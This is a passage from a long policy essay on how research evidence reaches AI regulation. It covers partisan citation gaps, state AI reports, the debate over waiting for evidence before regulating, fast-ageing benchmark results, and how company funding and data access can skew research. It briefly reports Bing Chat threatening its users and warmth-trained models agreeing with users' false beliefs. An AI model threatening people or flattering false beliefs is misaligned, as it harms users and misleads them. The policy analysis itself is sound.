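Agencies sometimes act on rules without taking public comment. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Access Denied* (2025) counted 591 rules that six federal science agencies issued, rolled back or delayed between 20 January and 31 July 2025, and found that the agencies had taken no public comment on 182 of them. The group campaigns on this subject, and the law allows some narrow exceptions, so some of the 182 may have been proper. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) points out that many of the methods agencies use to avoid comment take legal effect immediately, so companies may benefit from a delayed deadline before any court has reviewed the delay. When an agency skips the comment period, there is no docket in which to count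 citations, so studies like Tran's cannot show what evidence, if any, the agency used.

### The research that legislators cite

Regulators work within laws that legislators write, and American legislators of different parties rarely cite the same research. Furnas, LaPira and Wang, in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (2025), examined 49,345 documents from congressional committees and 191,118 from think tanks with a clear political leaning. Both sides cited only 5% to 6% of the scientific papers in these documents. Because a paper with a single citation cannot have one from each side, the researchers calculated that only about 12% to 13% would have citations from both if party made no difference. The actual overlap was less than half that. Among papers that committees had cited at least twice, both parties had cited 31.1%, compared with an expected 58.7%.

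The parties work on different subjects, but this explains only part of the gap. Furnas and colleagues matched documents with nearly identical titles and still found little overlap in the research they cited. In one pair about the minimum wage, a left-leaning think tank cited research on who gains and loses income, while a right-leaning one cited research on jobs almost exclusively. Of the 62 papers cited in the pair, only one appeared in both documents. Both documents could have given a legislator a misleading picture even if the studies they cited were sound.

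Committees under Democratic control were also nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science in a document as those under Republican control. This does not necessarily mean that Republicans use less evidence, since committees also learn from companies, regulators and other sources. Scientists also lean towards the Democrats and may choose topics that interest Democratic politicians.

For AI the overlap may be smaller still. In *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) found that both parties cited the same computer science paper only 20% to 25% as often as expected by chance. For economics, the figure was about half. The papers that both parties cited tended to be older and more prominent among scientists, and were less likely to be preprints. Research on the newest AI models is recent and has had no time to become prominent.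 These findings are a reason to expect division over AI research, but they aren't direct evidence of it, because the congressional documents end in early 2021, before most politicians took much interest in AI, and computer science covers much more than AI.

### State reports on AI

*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 American states had asked a committee to study AI before legislating, and 18 of them had published reports. It compared the risks in those reports with those in the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue drawn from the research literature.

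The reports called for a balance between benefits and risks but consistently gave more weight to the benefits. Their discussion of risks tended to be brief and vague, and only partly matched the catalogue. Researchers also tend to describe harm as arising from a system together with the people and institutions that use it, whereas the committees listed risks one by one. For instance, a committee might name bias as a risk of hiring software without asking whether recruiters will overrule the software when it is wrong.

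The committees may have read the research despite the poor match. They may have known of a risk but thought it outside the state's powers or too remote to include. The researchers work mostly in human–computer interaction, the study of how people use technology, and argue that their field should have more influence on policy. They acknowledge that neither the policymakers' view nor the researchers' is ideal. Even so, a legislator who relied on one of these reports would learn more about what AI might do for the state than about what could go wrong. The reports may also influence legislation. Migineishvili and colleagues cite earlier work which found that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws.

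### What citation databases miss

Most large studies of this kind, including the two on Congress, depend on Overton, a database that collects policy documents and detects the references in them. Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, examined all 17.5 million documents in Overton as of June 2025. Only 7.7% had a detectable reference to academic work. The share varied by country, language, type of source and subject, so a comparison between two governments may partly reflect how well Overton covers each.

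Overton's software finds text that resembles a reference, extracts details such as the title and year, and searches for them in Crossref, a register of academic publications. It can miss a report that mentions "researchers at Michigan" without a footnote, and it will have trouble with any paper that Crossref does not list. This could be a particular problem for AI research, much of which first appears as preprints. Furnas and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of the papers cited by only one party's committees were preprints, compared with the 41.9% in comments on AI. Most of that gap probably reflects real differences in subject and period, but some of it could be due to the software missing preprints.

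The database also counts documents from think tanks, charities and international organisations as policy, along with those from governments, so a paper "cited in policy" may have been cited only in a pamphlet that no official has read. Trends can also mislead. In the committee and think tank documents that Furnas and colleagues studied, the share citing science rose from under 20% in 1995 to over 35% in 2020. Across Overton as a whole, newer documents are less likely than older ones to cite academic work. Both can be true, presumably because the database includes so many recent documents of kinds that seldom cite research.

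Even a perfect method for detecting citations would miss much of a study's influence, because an official may learn of the study in a meeting, or read it and never cite it. The method would also count the European Commission's passage on hiring software as a success for Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues, although the passage contains none of their argument.

Tran and colleagues recorded each article's publication status and whether it came from the commenter's own organisation, but not who funded it. Their counts also cannot be used, then, to calculate what share of the research reaching American regulators was publicly funded. An author's employer is a poor guide to the funder, because companies fund university research and public grants support projects with company partners. The researchers identified many of the cited articles by their registration numbers, so someone could look up the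 funding statements, where they exist, and estimate the share roughly.

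## Should rules wait for more research?

Officials who receive such uneven evidence could wait for better research before they regulate, and few politicians would object in principle. In 2021 the Biden administration issued a memorandum telling American agencies to base their decisions on the best available science and data. In 2025 the Trump administration withdrew it and issued an order requiring agencies to rely on reproducible and transparent science. Tran and colleagues point out that the two administrations disagreed sharply about regulation but agreed that agencies should base decisions on science. That principle doesn't settle how an agency should act when the research doesn't exist yet, and AI researchers disagree about what it should do.

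### The case for evidence first

The dispute grew out of SB 1047, the Californian AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Transformer, an AI policy publication, noticed a sudden rise in calls for "evidence-based policy", many of them from critics of the bill who doubted that AI models could cause a catastrophe. That month, seventeen researchers set out the argument more carefully in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They start from how little is known about the risks. Experts disagree about which ones matter most, whether and when they will appear, and who should deal with them. The researchers conclude that policymakers who want "highly committal" measures should have evidence that meets "a high evidentiary standard", and warn that a major law may otherwise do more harm than good.

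Bommasani and colleagues do not explain how a badly informed law does harm, but one of their examples suggests an answer. The EU's AI Act and a US executive order both placed extra duties on developers who used more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. Bommasani and colleagues saw no solid evidence for these thresholds. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers questions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that this may make training thresholds less effective. A law that relies on the wrong measure can burden the developer of a large but harmless model and miss a smaller one that does damage. Such a law can also be slow to correct. The EU, for example, had to pass another law just to postpone its rules on hiring software.

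Bommasani and colleagues also want researchers to measure "marginal risk", the risk that AI adds beyond that of existing technology. If a fraudster can find a convincing letter with a search engine, a chatbot that writes one may add little risk. This comparison should stop legislators from blaming AI for old problems, but applying it to future models requires guessing what those models will do.

The proposal called for governments to act rather than wait. It recommended public investment in research on a wide range of risks, from discrimination to biological weapons. It also recommended more transparency from developers, perhaps a register of advanced models, and a system to detect harm early. A "blueprint" would match each possible development, such as a new capability or a proven harm, with a response. People who disagree about whether a danger will arise could still agree on how to respond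 if it does.

In July 2025 the group published a successor in *Science*. The group by then had twenty members, including all three leaders of California's expert group. They no longer asked for a high standard of evidence and focused on how governments could speed up the production of evidence. Stanford HAI, the AI institute where several members work, adds in its summary that policymakers need ways to bring credible evidence together and could help scientists reach a consensus.

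### The case against waiting

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, call evidence indispensable but object to setting too high a standard for it. A regulator who insists on evidence that nobody has will not act, which often suits the companies that could have supplied it. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes turned hostile and threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so outside researchers could learn little from the episode.

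Companies also have a reason not to create such evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could later help an opponent in court. If companies follow this advice, some dangers will leave no record for anyone to leak or study. Research grants cannot solve this problem, but a legal duty to document risks might.

The existing evidence is biased towards whatever is easy to measure. A developer can train a model not to insult an ethnic group and confirm with a simple test that the training worked. The model may still associate the group with worse jobs or worse character, which is harder to detect. A clean safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record helped persuade engineers to neglect warnings. Casper and colleagues take these biases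 as reasons to act before the evidence is complete. Some are equally good reasons to fund public research, since a research council can pay for the slow, difficult studies that companies don't want to do.

Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. That history shows that the tactic works, but not that everyone who asks for evidence is using it. They warn against treating all advocates of evidence-based policy as a single group.

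Casper and colleagues argue more convincingly that the proposal by Bommasani and colleagues has no end point. The first of its four milestones is a classification of AI risks, which they say the AI Risk Repository already offered when the proposal came out. If nobody says how much evidence would be enough, opponents of a rule can always ask for more. The blueprint, the last milestone, could solve this by specifying in advance how much would be enough, but it did not exist when legislators had to decide on SB 1047.

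The two sides also disagree about whether a prediction counts as evidence. Casper and colleagues quote a book co-written by Arvind Narayanan, one of the proposal's authors, which rejects estimates of how likely very advanced AI is to cause disaster because no past data exist to calibrate them. They respond that scientists predicted ozone depletion and global warming before anyone had detected them, and that the predictions prompted people to look. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes a middle position by counting simulations and stress tests as evidence alongside observed harm.

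All of this assumes that the rule, rather than the product, needs justifying. Migineishvili and colleagues draw on scholars who would instead ask what evidence of benefit justifies spreading AI so widely. Drug regulators already ask for similar evidence on new medicines. Such evidence would be hard to demand for a general-purpose chatbot, which has thousands of uses, but easier for a narrower product such as hiring software. The American state committees that Migineishvili and colleagues studied rarely considered slowing or refusing the adoption of AI.

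### The proposal's undisclosed company ties

The 2024 proposal listed only its authors' universities and research institutes. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen authors (Fei-Fei Li, Joelle Pineau, Gaël Varoquaux, Ion Stoica and Percy Liang) also had ties to companies that regulation might affect. One was Meta's vice-president for AI research, and the others had co-founded technology companies, including World Labs, Databricks and Together AI. In October 2024 the authors added a note that the text gave their personal views and that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but they did not name the companies.

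The closest thing to an answer appeared in an article in *Science*. Its acknowledgements name companies connected to Li, Stoica and Liang, and disclose that Sanjeev Arora worked part-time for Meta and that Yejin Choi consulted for the chip maker NVIDIA.

The authors should have disclosed these ties from the start, because they were advising legislators on whether to regulate the industry. A legislator who knew about the ties might have read the call for a high standard more sceptically. But the ties do not show that anyone shaped the argument to suit a company. Twelve of the authors were not on Casper and colleagues' list, and the authors favoured more transparency from developers, which could have created work for some of the companies concerned.

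### The evidence dilemma

AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. The latest International AI Safety Report calls this the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work or even do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The report does not recommend which risk to prefer.

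According to the report, the dilemma comes from two kinds of ignorance. The first affects everyone. Even developers cannot always predict how a new model will behave, and tests before release do not reliably show what it will do in use. The second affects only people outside the companies, who do not know things the developers know, such as what data they used for training and what safety problems they ran into. Research can reduce the first kind, but reducing the second requires companies to share what they know. A government can order them to do that long before scientists agree on how dangerous AI is.

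Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a similar distinction, between "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and "process" rules, which govern how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient, for example, is a substantive rule, while requiring nutrition facts on the package is a process rule. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they argue that uncertainty is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will help reduce it.

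They list fifteen goals for such rules. Developers would have to register their most advanced models, assess the risks, pay for an independent assessment, monitor how people use the models and report serious incidents. Whistleblowers would have legal protection. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully met nine of the fifteen, while Britain and Canada had met only the first, a public institute for AI. California has since met some of the goals with SB 53.

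The two sides largely agree about these measures, such as having developers report accidents. In 2024 Bommasani and colleagues called for incident reports, testing and monitoring without saying clearly what the law should require. In 2025 they recommended that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, encourage testing before release and protect outside researchers from legal action. They also acknowledged that people had misused calls for evidence to justify inaction, citing Casper and colleagues' paper. The two sides still disagree mostly about substantive rules, such as a ban on releasing a certain kind of model, and would probably still have disagreed about parts of SB 1047.

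Casper and colleagues are perhaps too relaxed about the burden of process rules. They describe the danger that a poorly chosen threshold would impose unnecessary paperwork on a few companies as practically negligible, and note that the leading developers have already promised to do much of what they propose. But process rules also burden the regulator. Nine of their fifteen goals are requirements to produce documents, and Wagner's work on information capture shows what can happen when an agency receives more than its staff can read. A disclosure rule may also face the same demand for proof as any other rule, as the American "model card" requirements for health software did. A legislature that imposes a reporting duty should therefore pay someone to read the reports and find out whether they are useful.

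### Which findings go out of date

Rule-makers who wait for research also assume that the results will still be true when they arrive, but AI can change a great deal in a few months. Norway's AI centres run for five years, and the government set aside the money almost two years before the research council chose them.

One example is ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of short puzzle games on a coloured grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim, so a model has to work out both by trying moves. To beat the test, it must solve new games in no more moves than people need. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that humans could solve every game, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. By early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November its successor,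 GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), but 70.3% on the standard setup.

The difference of almost 30 points between those two results came from the setup alone. In July OpenAI had tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by changing two settings so that the model kept its previous reasoning and condensed its history when it grew too long (OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026)). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with OpenAI's. A regulator who reads that a model "cannot" do something should ask when and how the researchers tested it.

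Findings about what AI cannot do go out of date fastest. A rule that relied on the March result would have lost its factual basis within six months. Findings that a model can do something last longer, because later models will usually be able to do it too. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained that they had to publish an update between editions of their review of the science because a single annual report could not capture the pace of change. A state institute that can repeat its tests with every new model is therefore better suited to measuring capabilities than a research centre on a five-year grant.

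Research on how institutions use AI should hold up better. Police reviewers, for example, have trouble matching strangers' faces whichever algorithm picked out the candidates. Whether a rejected job applicant can find out that software ranked her, and who compensates her if it ranked her wrongly, depends on contracts and the law, which a new version of the software does not change. The size of these problems may change, since a more accurate tool makes fewer mistakes but may also lead people to stop checking it. Researchers would then have to repeat their measurements, but they would already know what to measure.

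Test scores, however recent, cannot replace the slower work of studying what happens when people use AI systems. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice or agreeing with a user's false beliefs, yet their scores on standard tests hardly differed from those of more reliable models.

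But even durable findings may come too late if legislators wait for them before starting work. The EU's rules on hiring software will have taken more than six years from proposal to application. If the European Commission had first waited for a five-year research programme to finish, and the law had then taken as long, the rules would have applied from late 2032. A legislature can avoid adding the two delays together by funding the research while it drafts the law and leaving details that depend on current capabilities to guidance that officials can revise quickly. Relying on guidance gives officials more discretion, and companies and campaigners will both try to influence how they use it.

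Some studies have to start early whether or not a rule is planned. To learn how AI has changed a welfare office, researchers need to know how the office worked before it adopted the software, and they cannot observe that afterwards. Even registers as good as Denmark's won't show how caseworkers used to reach a decision.

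## How can funding bias research without anyone cheating?

Regulators can rely entirely on honest studies and still get a false picture if an interested company has influenced which studies exist and what they measure. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how technology companies can do this without fraud. The companies can publish only their favourable findings, design studies that are unlikely to find harm, fund researchers whose methods already suit them, pay for research that points to other causes of harm, and decide who gets access to their data. Most of the examples come from social media, but several of the companies also develop AI, and AI companies control their data in much the same way.

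### Accurate studies, partial picture

Meta's internal research found that content bordering on the subject of eating disorders made up 10.5% of the feeds of teenagers with body image problems, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. This doesn't prove that the content caused the problems, because teenagers who already dislike their bodies may look for it. Independent researchers could try to find out, but Meta has not given them the data.

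Companies can choose which of their studies to publish. Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several important accounts at once. The company had acted during a surge in hate speech in 2020 that later subsided on other platforms too, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. Facebook has had trouble with hate speech since it began and has presumably tried many remedies, yet Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook study of one that failed. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A company that tests twenty ineffective remedies can therefore expect about one to look successful, and it can publish an accurate report of that test while leaving the others unpublished.

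The choice of what to measure can also bias research. X, then called Twitter, studied whether notes written by users could slow the spread of misleading posts. Its researchers measured engagement with posts after a note was added and found a meaningful reduction. But most of the sharing had happened before the note appeared. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, counting all the sharing would have led to a very different conclusion.

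Research can also draw attention to another cause of the same harm. Coca-Cola has paid for extensive research on how lack of exercise contributes to obesity. The link is real, but a health ministry that reads mostly about exercise may neglect sugar. Similarly, a Facebook study argued that users were more responsible for polarisation than the company's algorithm. Google, Facebook and Twitter have all funded or assisted research on labels and other "nudges" to stop users sharing undesirable content. A regulator that knows this literature well may consider warning users before it considers changing the product.

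Finally, a company can set the terms on which outside researchers use its data. Academics who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Facebook, waited almost two years for the data. They had written several papers before anyone discovered that nearly half of the users with identified political preferences were missing. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see no sign that this was intentional, but the academics had no other source to check the data against. In a later project, Meta agreed to give four laboratories data on teenage users but barred them from asking which content the teenagers saw, so they cannot test Meta's finding about eating disorders, however good their methods.

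### The Meta election studies

Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta let a group of academics run experiments on consenting Facebook and Instagram users. Under the terms described in UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, the academics chose the questions and designs, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. Meta could not censor findings, and the lead academics had the final say over what they wrote.

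Bak-Coleman and colleagues are more critical of these terms. The two academics who led the project already had ties to Meta, and they could recruit only people who had worked with the company in Social Science One. Meta had to approve every experiment. The project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission".

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned Facebook users to either the normal feed, which an algorithm ranks, or a feed that showed the newest posts first. After three months, the type of feed had no detectable effect on polarisation or other key attitudes, although the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed. In a companion experiment, removing reshared posts from 23,000 users' feeds for three months also had no detectable effect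 on their beliefs. Guess told Princeton SPIA (2023), his university's school of public affairs, that algorithms and viral features strongly affect what people see, but that the team had found limited evidence of an effect on political attitudes.

However, Meta changed Facebook's normal feed during the experiment by introducing 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used another set of Meta's data and found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. They concluded that the measures might explain a considerable part of the difference that Guess and colleagues had reported.

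The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the periods did not match exactly. Bagchi and colleagues also note that a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the measures' effect. The problem is still serious, because the experiment compared the newest-first feed with an algorithm that Meta had temporarily made more cautious, so its results may not apply to the algorithm Facebook normally uses.

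Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the measures to fitting air filters in a factory only while someone is measuring its pollution. The comparison is a little unfair, since it suggests that Meta acted to influence the study. A disputed election had given the company an obvious reason to act, and Bagchi's team praised it for doing so, according to Courthouse News. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also call the measures secret, although *The New York Times* reported on some of them. Still, Guess and colleagues did not mention the measures in their paper, so its reviewers could not take them into account.

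The project's defenders had pointed out that the academics registered their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, as an assurance that they had hidden nothing. Registration restrained the academics, but Meta had no duty to register changes to its product. Guess and colleagues had also acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. The editors of *Science*, which published the study, later wrote that the emergency measures may have swayed its conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. By then Meta had cited the paper to support its position that Facebook does not polarise Americans.

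The emergency measures cannot explain all the project's reassuring results. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, researchers studied about 63,000 users of the two platforms, removing political advertisements from the feeds of a random subset for the six weeks before the election. They found no detectable effect on polarisation, turnout or views of the candidates. That experiment ended before the shift that Bagchi and colleagues observed. Not every paper in the series was favourable to Meta, either. One reported substantial political segregation in the news that Facebook users saw, though a letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), argued that this paper had blamed the algorithm without sufficient evidence.

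Another criticism is that the project used a stricter standard of proof than Meta's earlier research on the benefits of Facebook. When the project paid people to stay off Facebook, votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6%. Chance alone would produce a result at least that large about 1.5% of the time (p = 0.015), which is well within the usual 5% limit. But the researchers had tested many outcomes, which made it more likely that one would pass by luck. After they corrected for this, the p-value rose to 0.076 and they treated the result as not significant. In Meta's earlier research, one study of well-being accepted p-values of up to 0.1, and studies that credited Facebook with raising voter turnout used the ordinary 5% limit.

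The later, stricter standard is easier to defend than the earlier ones because correcting for multiple tests is good practice. The researchers need not have chosen any of these standards to please Meta. But the benefits passed a looser standard than the one the harms failed, so a reader who compares the published findings may conclude that the benefits are better established than they are.

### How a company can bias a field by choosing whom to fund

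Selective funding is harder to detect because every study it pays for may be sound. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, illustrate this with a disaster in heart medicine. In the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed about drugs that suppress arrhythmias (irregular heartbeats). Arrhythmias set off most heart attacks, so suppressing them seemed likely to save lives. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious. It treated only high-risk patients and judged a drug by whether patients survived, which took years to establish. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic and judged a drug by whether it suppressed arrhythmias, which took only days or weeks and cost far less.

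Drug companies chose to work with Morganroth and Winkle, and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs. Company money helped researchers who used the quick test publish many papers, write textbooks and join official advisory panels. The test gradually became standard, even among cardiologists who took no company money. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts.

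In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands. Yet Morganroth had held the same views before the companies funded him, and many industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. The companies had given more resources to people who already agreed with them, so they had not needed to change anyone's mind.

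This is called industrial selection. To show that it can happen without corruption, Holman and Bruner built a computer model in which money cannot affect anyone's judgement. Twenty simulated researchers choose whether to give a drug or withhold it. Withholding it works 50% of the time and giving it works 45% of the time, so patients are better off without it. Each researcher measures success slightly differently, and some methods make the drug look better than it is. Researchers test whichever option they currently believe in, share their results and revise their beliefs according to the rules of probability. Occasionally one leaves, and a newcomer adopts the method of an existing researcher, most often one who runs many trials.

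A company then funds every researcher whose method makes the drug appear to work more than 48% of the time. The money only lets them run more trials, which gives their results more weight with colleagues and makes newcomers more likely to copy their methods. Even modest funding made the group less likely to agree on the better option, and more funding reduced the chance further. When all the researchers used the same method, the company had no effect because it could not select among them.

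Holman and Bruner then added a public funder that supported every researcher who ran more than a certain number of trials. Some researchers passed that threshold only because of company money, so they received public money too. The group did worse than it would have if the public funder had ignored company-funded trials. Something similar may have happened in heart medicine, where many industry-funded researchers also held grants from the National Institutes of Health.

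Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that no company could know in advance how each researcher's method would turn out. In their model, the company has to learn this by funding researchers and watching their results. It still misled the simulated scientists, and more easily when their methods varied more. A public funder that chose projects at random made this harder. However, the simulated company could fund as many scientists as it liked, which few real companies can afford to do. Both models show that industrial selection can happen among honest researchers, but not how common it is.

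### An invented example

An example with invented numbers shows what happens when a public funder rewards past output. Suppose 100 laboratories study whether an AI product harms its users. Twenty "low" labs use methods that find harm 30% of the time, and 80 "high" labs use methods that find it 70% of the time. Each lab would publish one paper, but the company that makes the product pays the low labs to publish three each. A public funder then pays for 70 more papers.

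| Situation | Papers from low labs | Papers from high labs | Share of all papers reporting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paper per lab | 20 | 80 | 62% (62 of 100) |
| Company triples the low labs' output | 60 | 80 | 53% (74 of 140) |
| Public funder adds 70 papers, divided by past output | 90 | 120 | 53% (111 of 210) |
| Public funder adds 70 papers, divided by number of labs | 74 | 136 | 56% (about 117 of 210) |
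| Public funder adds 70 papers, all from high labs | 60 | 150 | 59% (123 of 210) |

The company paid for only 40 papers and changed nobody's methods, but the share reporting harm fell by nine percentage points. The public funder then preserved this skew by awarding money on track record. If it had supported only the most productive labs, as in Holman and Bruner's model, all 70 papers would have come from the low labs and the share would have fallen to 45%. To bring the share back to 62%, the funder would have to pay for 160 papers from the high labs, four times as many as the company paid for.

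The example does not show which method is right. The high labs may be mistaking ordinary frustration for harm. If so, the company has improved the literature, and a funder that backs the high labs will make it worse. A funder needs scientific judgement, not just a count of papers, to decide which methods deserve more money.

### What sponsorship does in medicine and tobacco research

Medicine has the best evidence on whether sponsored research favours its sponsors, because researchers there have compared large numbers of similar studies. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto report that reviews combining many such comparisons have consistently found that industry-sponsored studies are significantly more likely to favour the sponsor's product. The sponsored studies were at least as well conducted as the others by the usual checks, so fraud or carelessness cannot be the main explanation. A sponsor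 may instead compare its drug with an unsuitable dose of a rival, choose a convenient measure of success, as the makers of the heart drugs did, or leave disappointing results unpublished.

Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, cite a review of nutrition research in which studies paid for entirely by industry were seven times as likely as those with no industry money to reach a favourable conclusion rather than an unfavourable one. Similarly, in research on second-hand smoke, scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to find a link with lung cancer.

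These comparisons do not prove that the money caused the whole difference. Drug companies tend to pay for large trials of drugs that already look promising, so some of their favourable results should be correct. This explanation is much weaker for tobacco, because scientists with and without company funding were studying the same smoke.

### Are technology companies like tobacco companies?

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares the influence of large technology companies on AI research with that of tobacco companies on health research. Casper and colleagues quote its thought experiment, in which more than 10,000 health researchers attend a conference on the harms of tobacco where tobacco companies have funded many of the speakers and much of the event. The passage alludes to NeurIPS, the large AI conference that Bommasani would like to see lead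 scientific consensus on AI policy.

The Abdallas also found that most of the computer science professors they examined had at some time worked for a large technology company or received money or an award from one. According to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025), the Abdallas found that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to such a company.

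The comparison with tobacco calls for caution. Much company money in computer science pays for building things, and a grant for better image recognition differs from a tobacco company's grant for research on lung cancer. The figure for ethics papers is more relevant, but it counts ties to companies and does not measure whether the papers favoured them. AI also has many benefits, so a favourable finding about it is more likely to be true than one about cigarettes. Finally, tobacco companies concealed for decades what they knew about the harms of smoking. Similar funding patterns do not prove similar intentions, and Carpenter and Moss would require proof of intent before calling anything capture.

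Academic AI research has also kept some of its own habits. In *Towards Industrial Convergence*, Houssard (2025) studied about 9,000 AI papers with published code and found that purely academic teams still wrote most of them and worked quite differently from industry teams. Mixed teams, however, leaned towards industry in their questions and practices, and their work was more successful. Houssard examined how teams handled papers and code, not what they concluded, so the study is evidence of academic independence only in working methods.

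The comparison with tobacco may understate technology companies' influence over research. Doctors in the 1950s could study smokers without a tobacco company's permission, but research on chatbot users often needs the cooperation of the company that runs the chatbot.

### What researchers have measured in AI

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how much AI research has links to companies. One of them, by Gnewuch and Ruas, examined the funding acknowledgements of papers at ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, large technology companies funded 10% of the papers, while public and non-profit bodies funded about half. The company share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Of the company-funded papers, 12% became highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none.

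These funding figures are a minimum, because they miss any support that authors did not acknowledge. They also exclude NeurIPS, which was not in the database, and end in 2022, before the rush of investment that followed ChatGPT. Bosten and Kleinberg examined authorship rather than funding in 58,687 papers on language technology published since 2000. Just under 28% had at least one author from a company, and more than a third did in 2024. Only 2.7% came entirely from companies, so most papers with company authors were joint work with academics.

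*Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) examined a different kind of support, free computing or model credits from companies. It linked 104,226 scientific papers to their funders and to the AI models the papers cited. Papers whose authors had received such credits were less likely to use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while publicly funded papers were more likely to use them. This is an association, and scientists who already preferred a company's model may have been the ones who applied for its credits. It still matters for the reliability of the research. If a company can change or withdraw a model that scientists reach only through its servers, those scientists face the same difficulty as the academics whose Facebook feed changed during their experiment.

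The closest evidence of a slant in the research itself comes from studies of social media. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for recent funding, employment or collaboration that linked the papers' authors to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but readers could have identified them from only 20% of the papers. Among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties that the journals' disclosure rules appeared to cover.

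The top tenth of authors had 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration, and those who had published six or more of the papers almost always had a tie to a company. Industrial selection would produce this pattern, but companies may also seek out scientists who are already prominent. Papers with ties received about twice as much attention as the others, and policy documents cited them more often.

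Company ties also varied by subject. They were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms themselves work. That fits the worry that companies favour research on users over research on their products. But the pattern doesn't show whether company ties affected results, and the researchers could not tell whether company money had changed anyone's interests or had gone to people already interested in those topics.

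None of these studies compares the conclusions of company-funded and independent research on the harms of AI, as medical reviewers have done for drugs. To make that comparison, someone would have to collect many studies of the same harm and sort them by funder. Sorting them would be difficult because Trišović and Sivaloganathan could identify no funder for 48% of the papers they examined.

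## How much influence do AI companies have inside public programmes?

Companies can also affect publicly funded research by joining the programmes that pay for it. They may contribute money or computing power, receive grants, or sit on the bodies that choose the themes. Norway's user partners take part by invitation, as do most of the companies described below. To call such participation capture, in Carpenter and Moss's sense, a critic has to show that a company deliberately turned a programme away from its public purpose.

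### Amazon and the National Science Foundation

In 2019 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon began a joint programme on fairness in AI. Each committed $10 million through 2021, according to *Amazon’s Role in AI Fairness Research Raises Eyebrows*, a Seattle Times article reprinted by Government Technology. The programme made 21 grants in its first two rounds and 13 in its last round, which NSF (2022) valued at up to $9.5 million.

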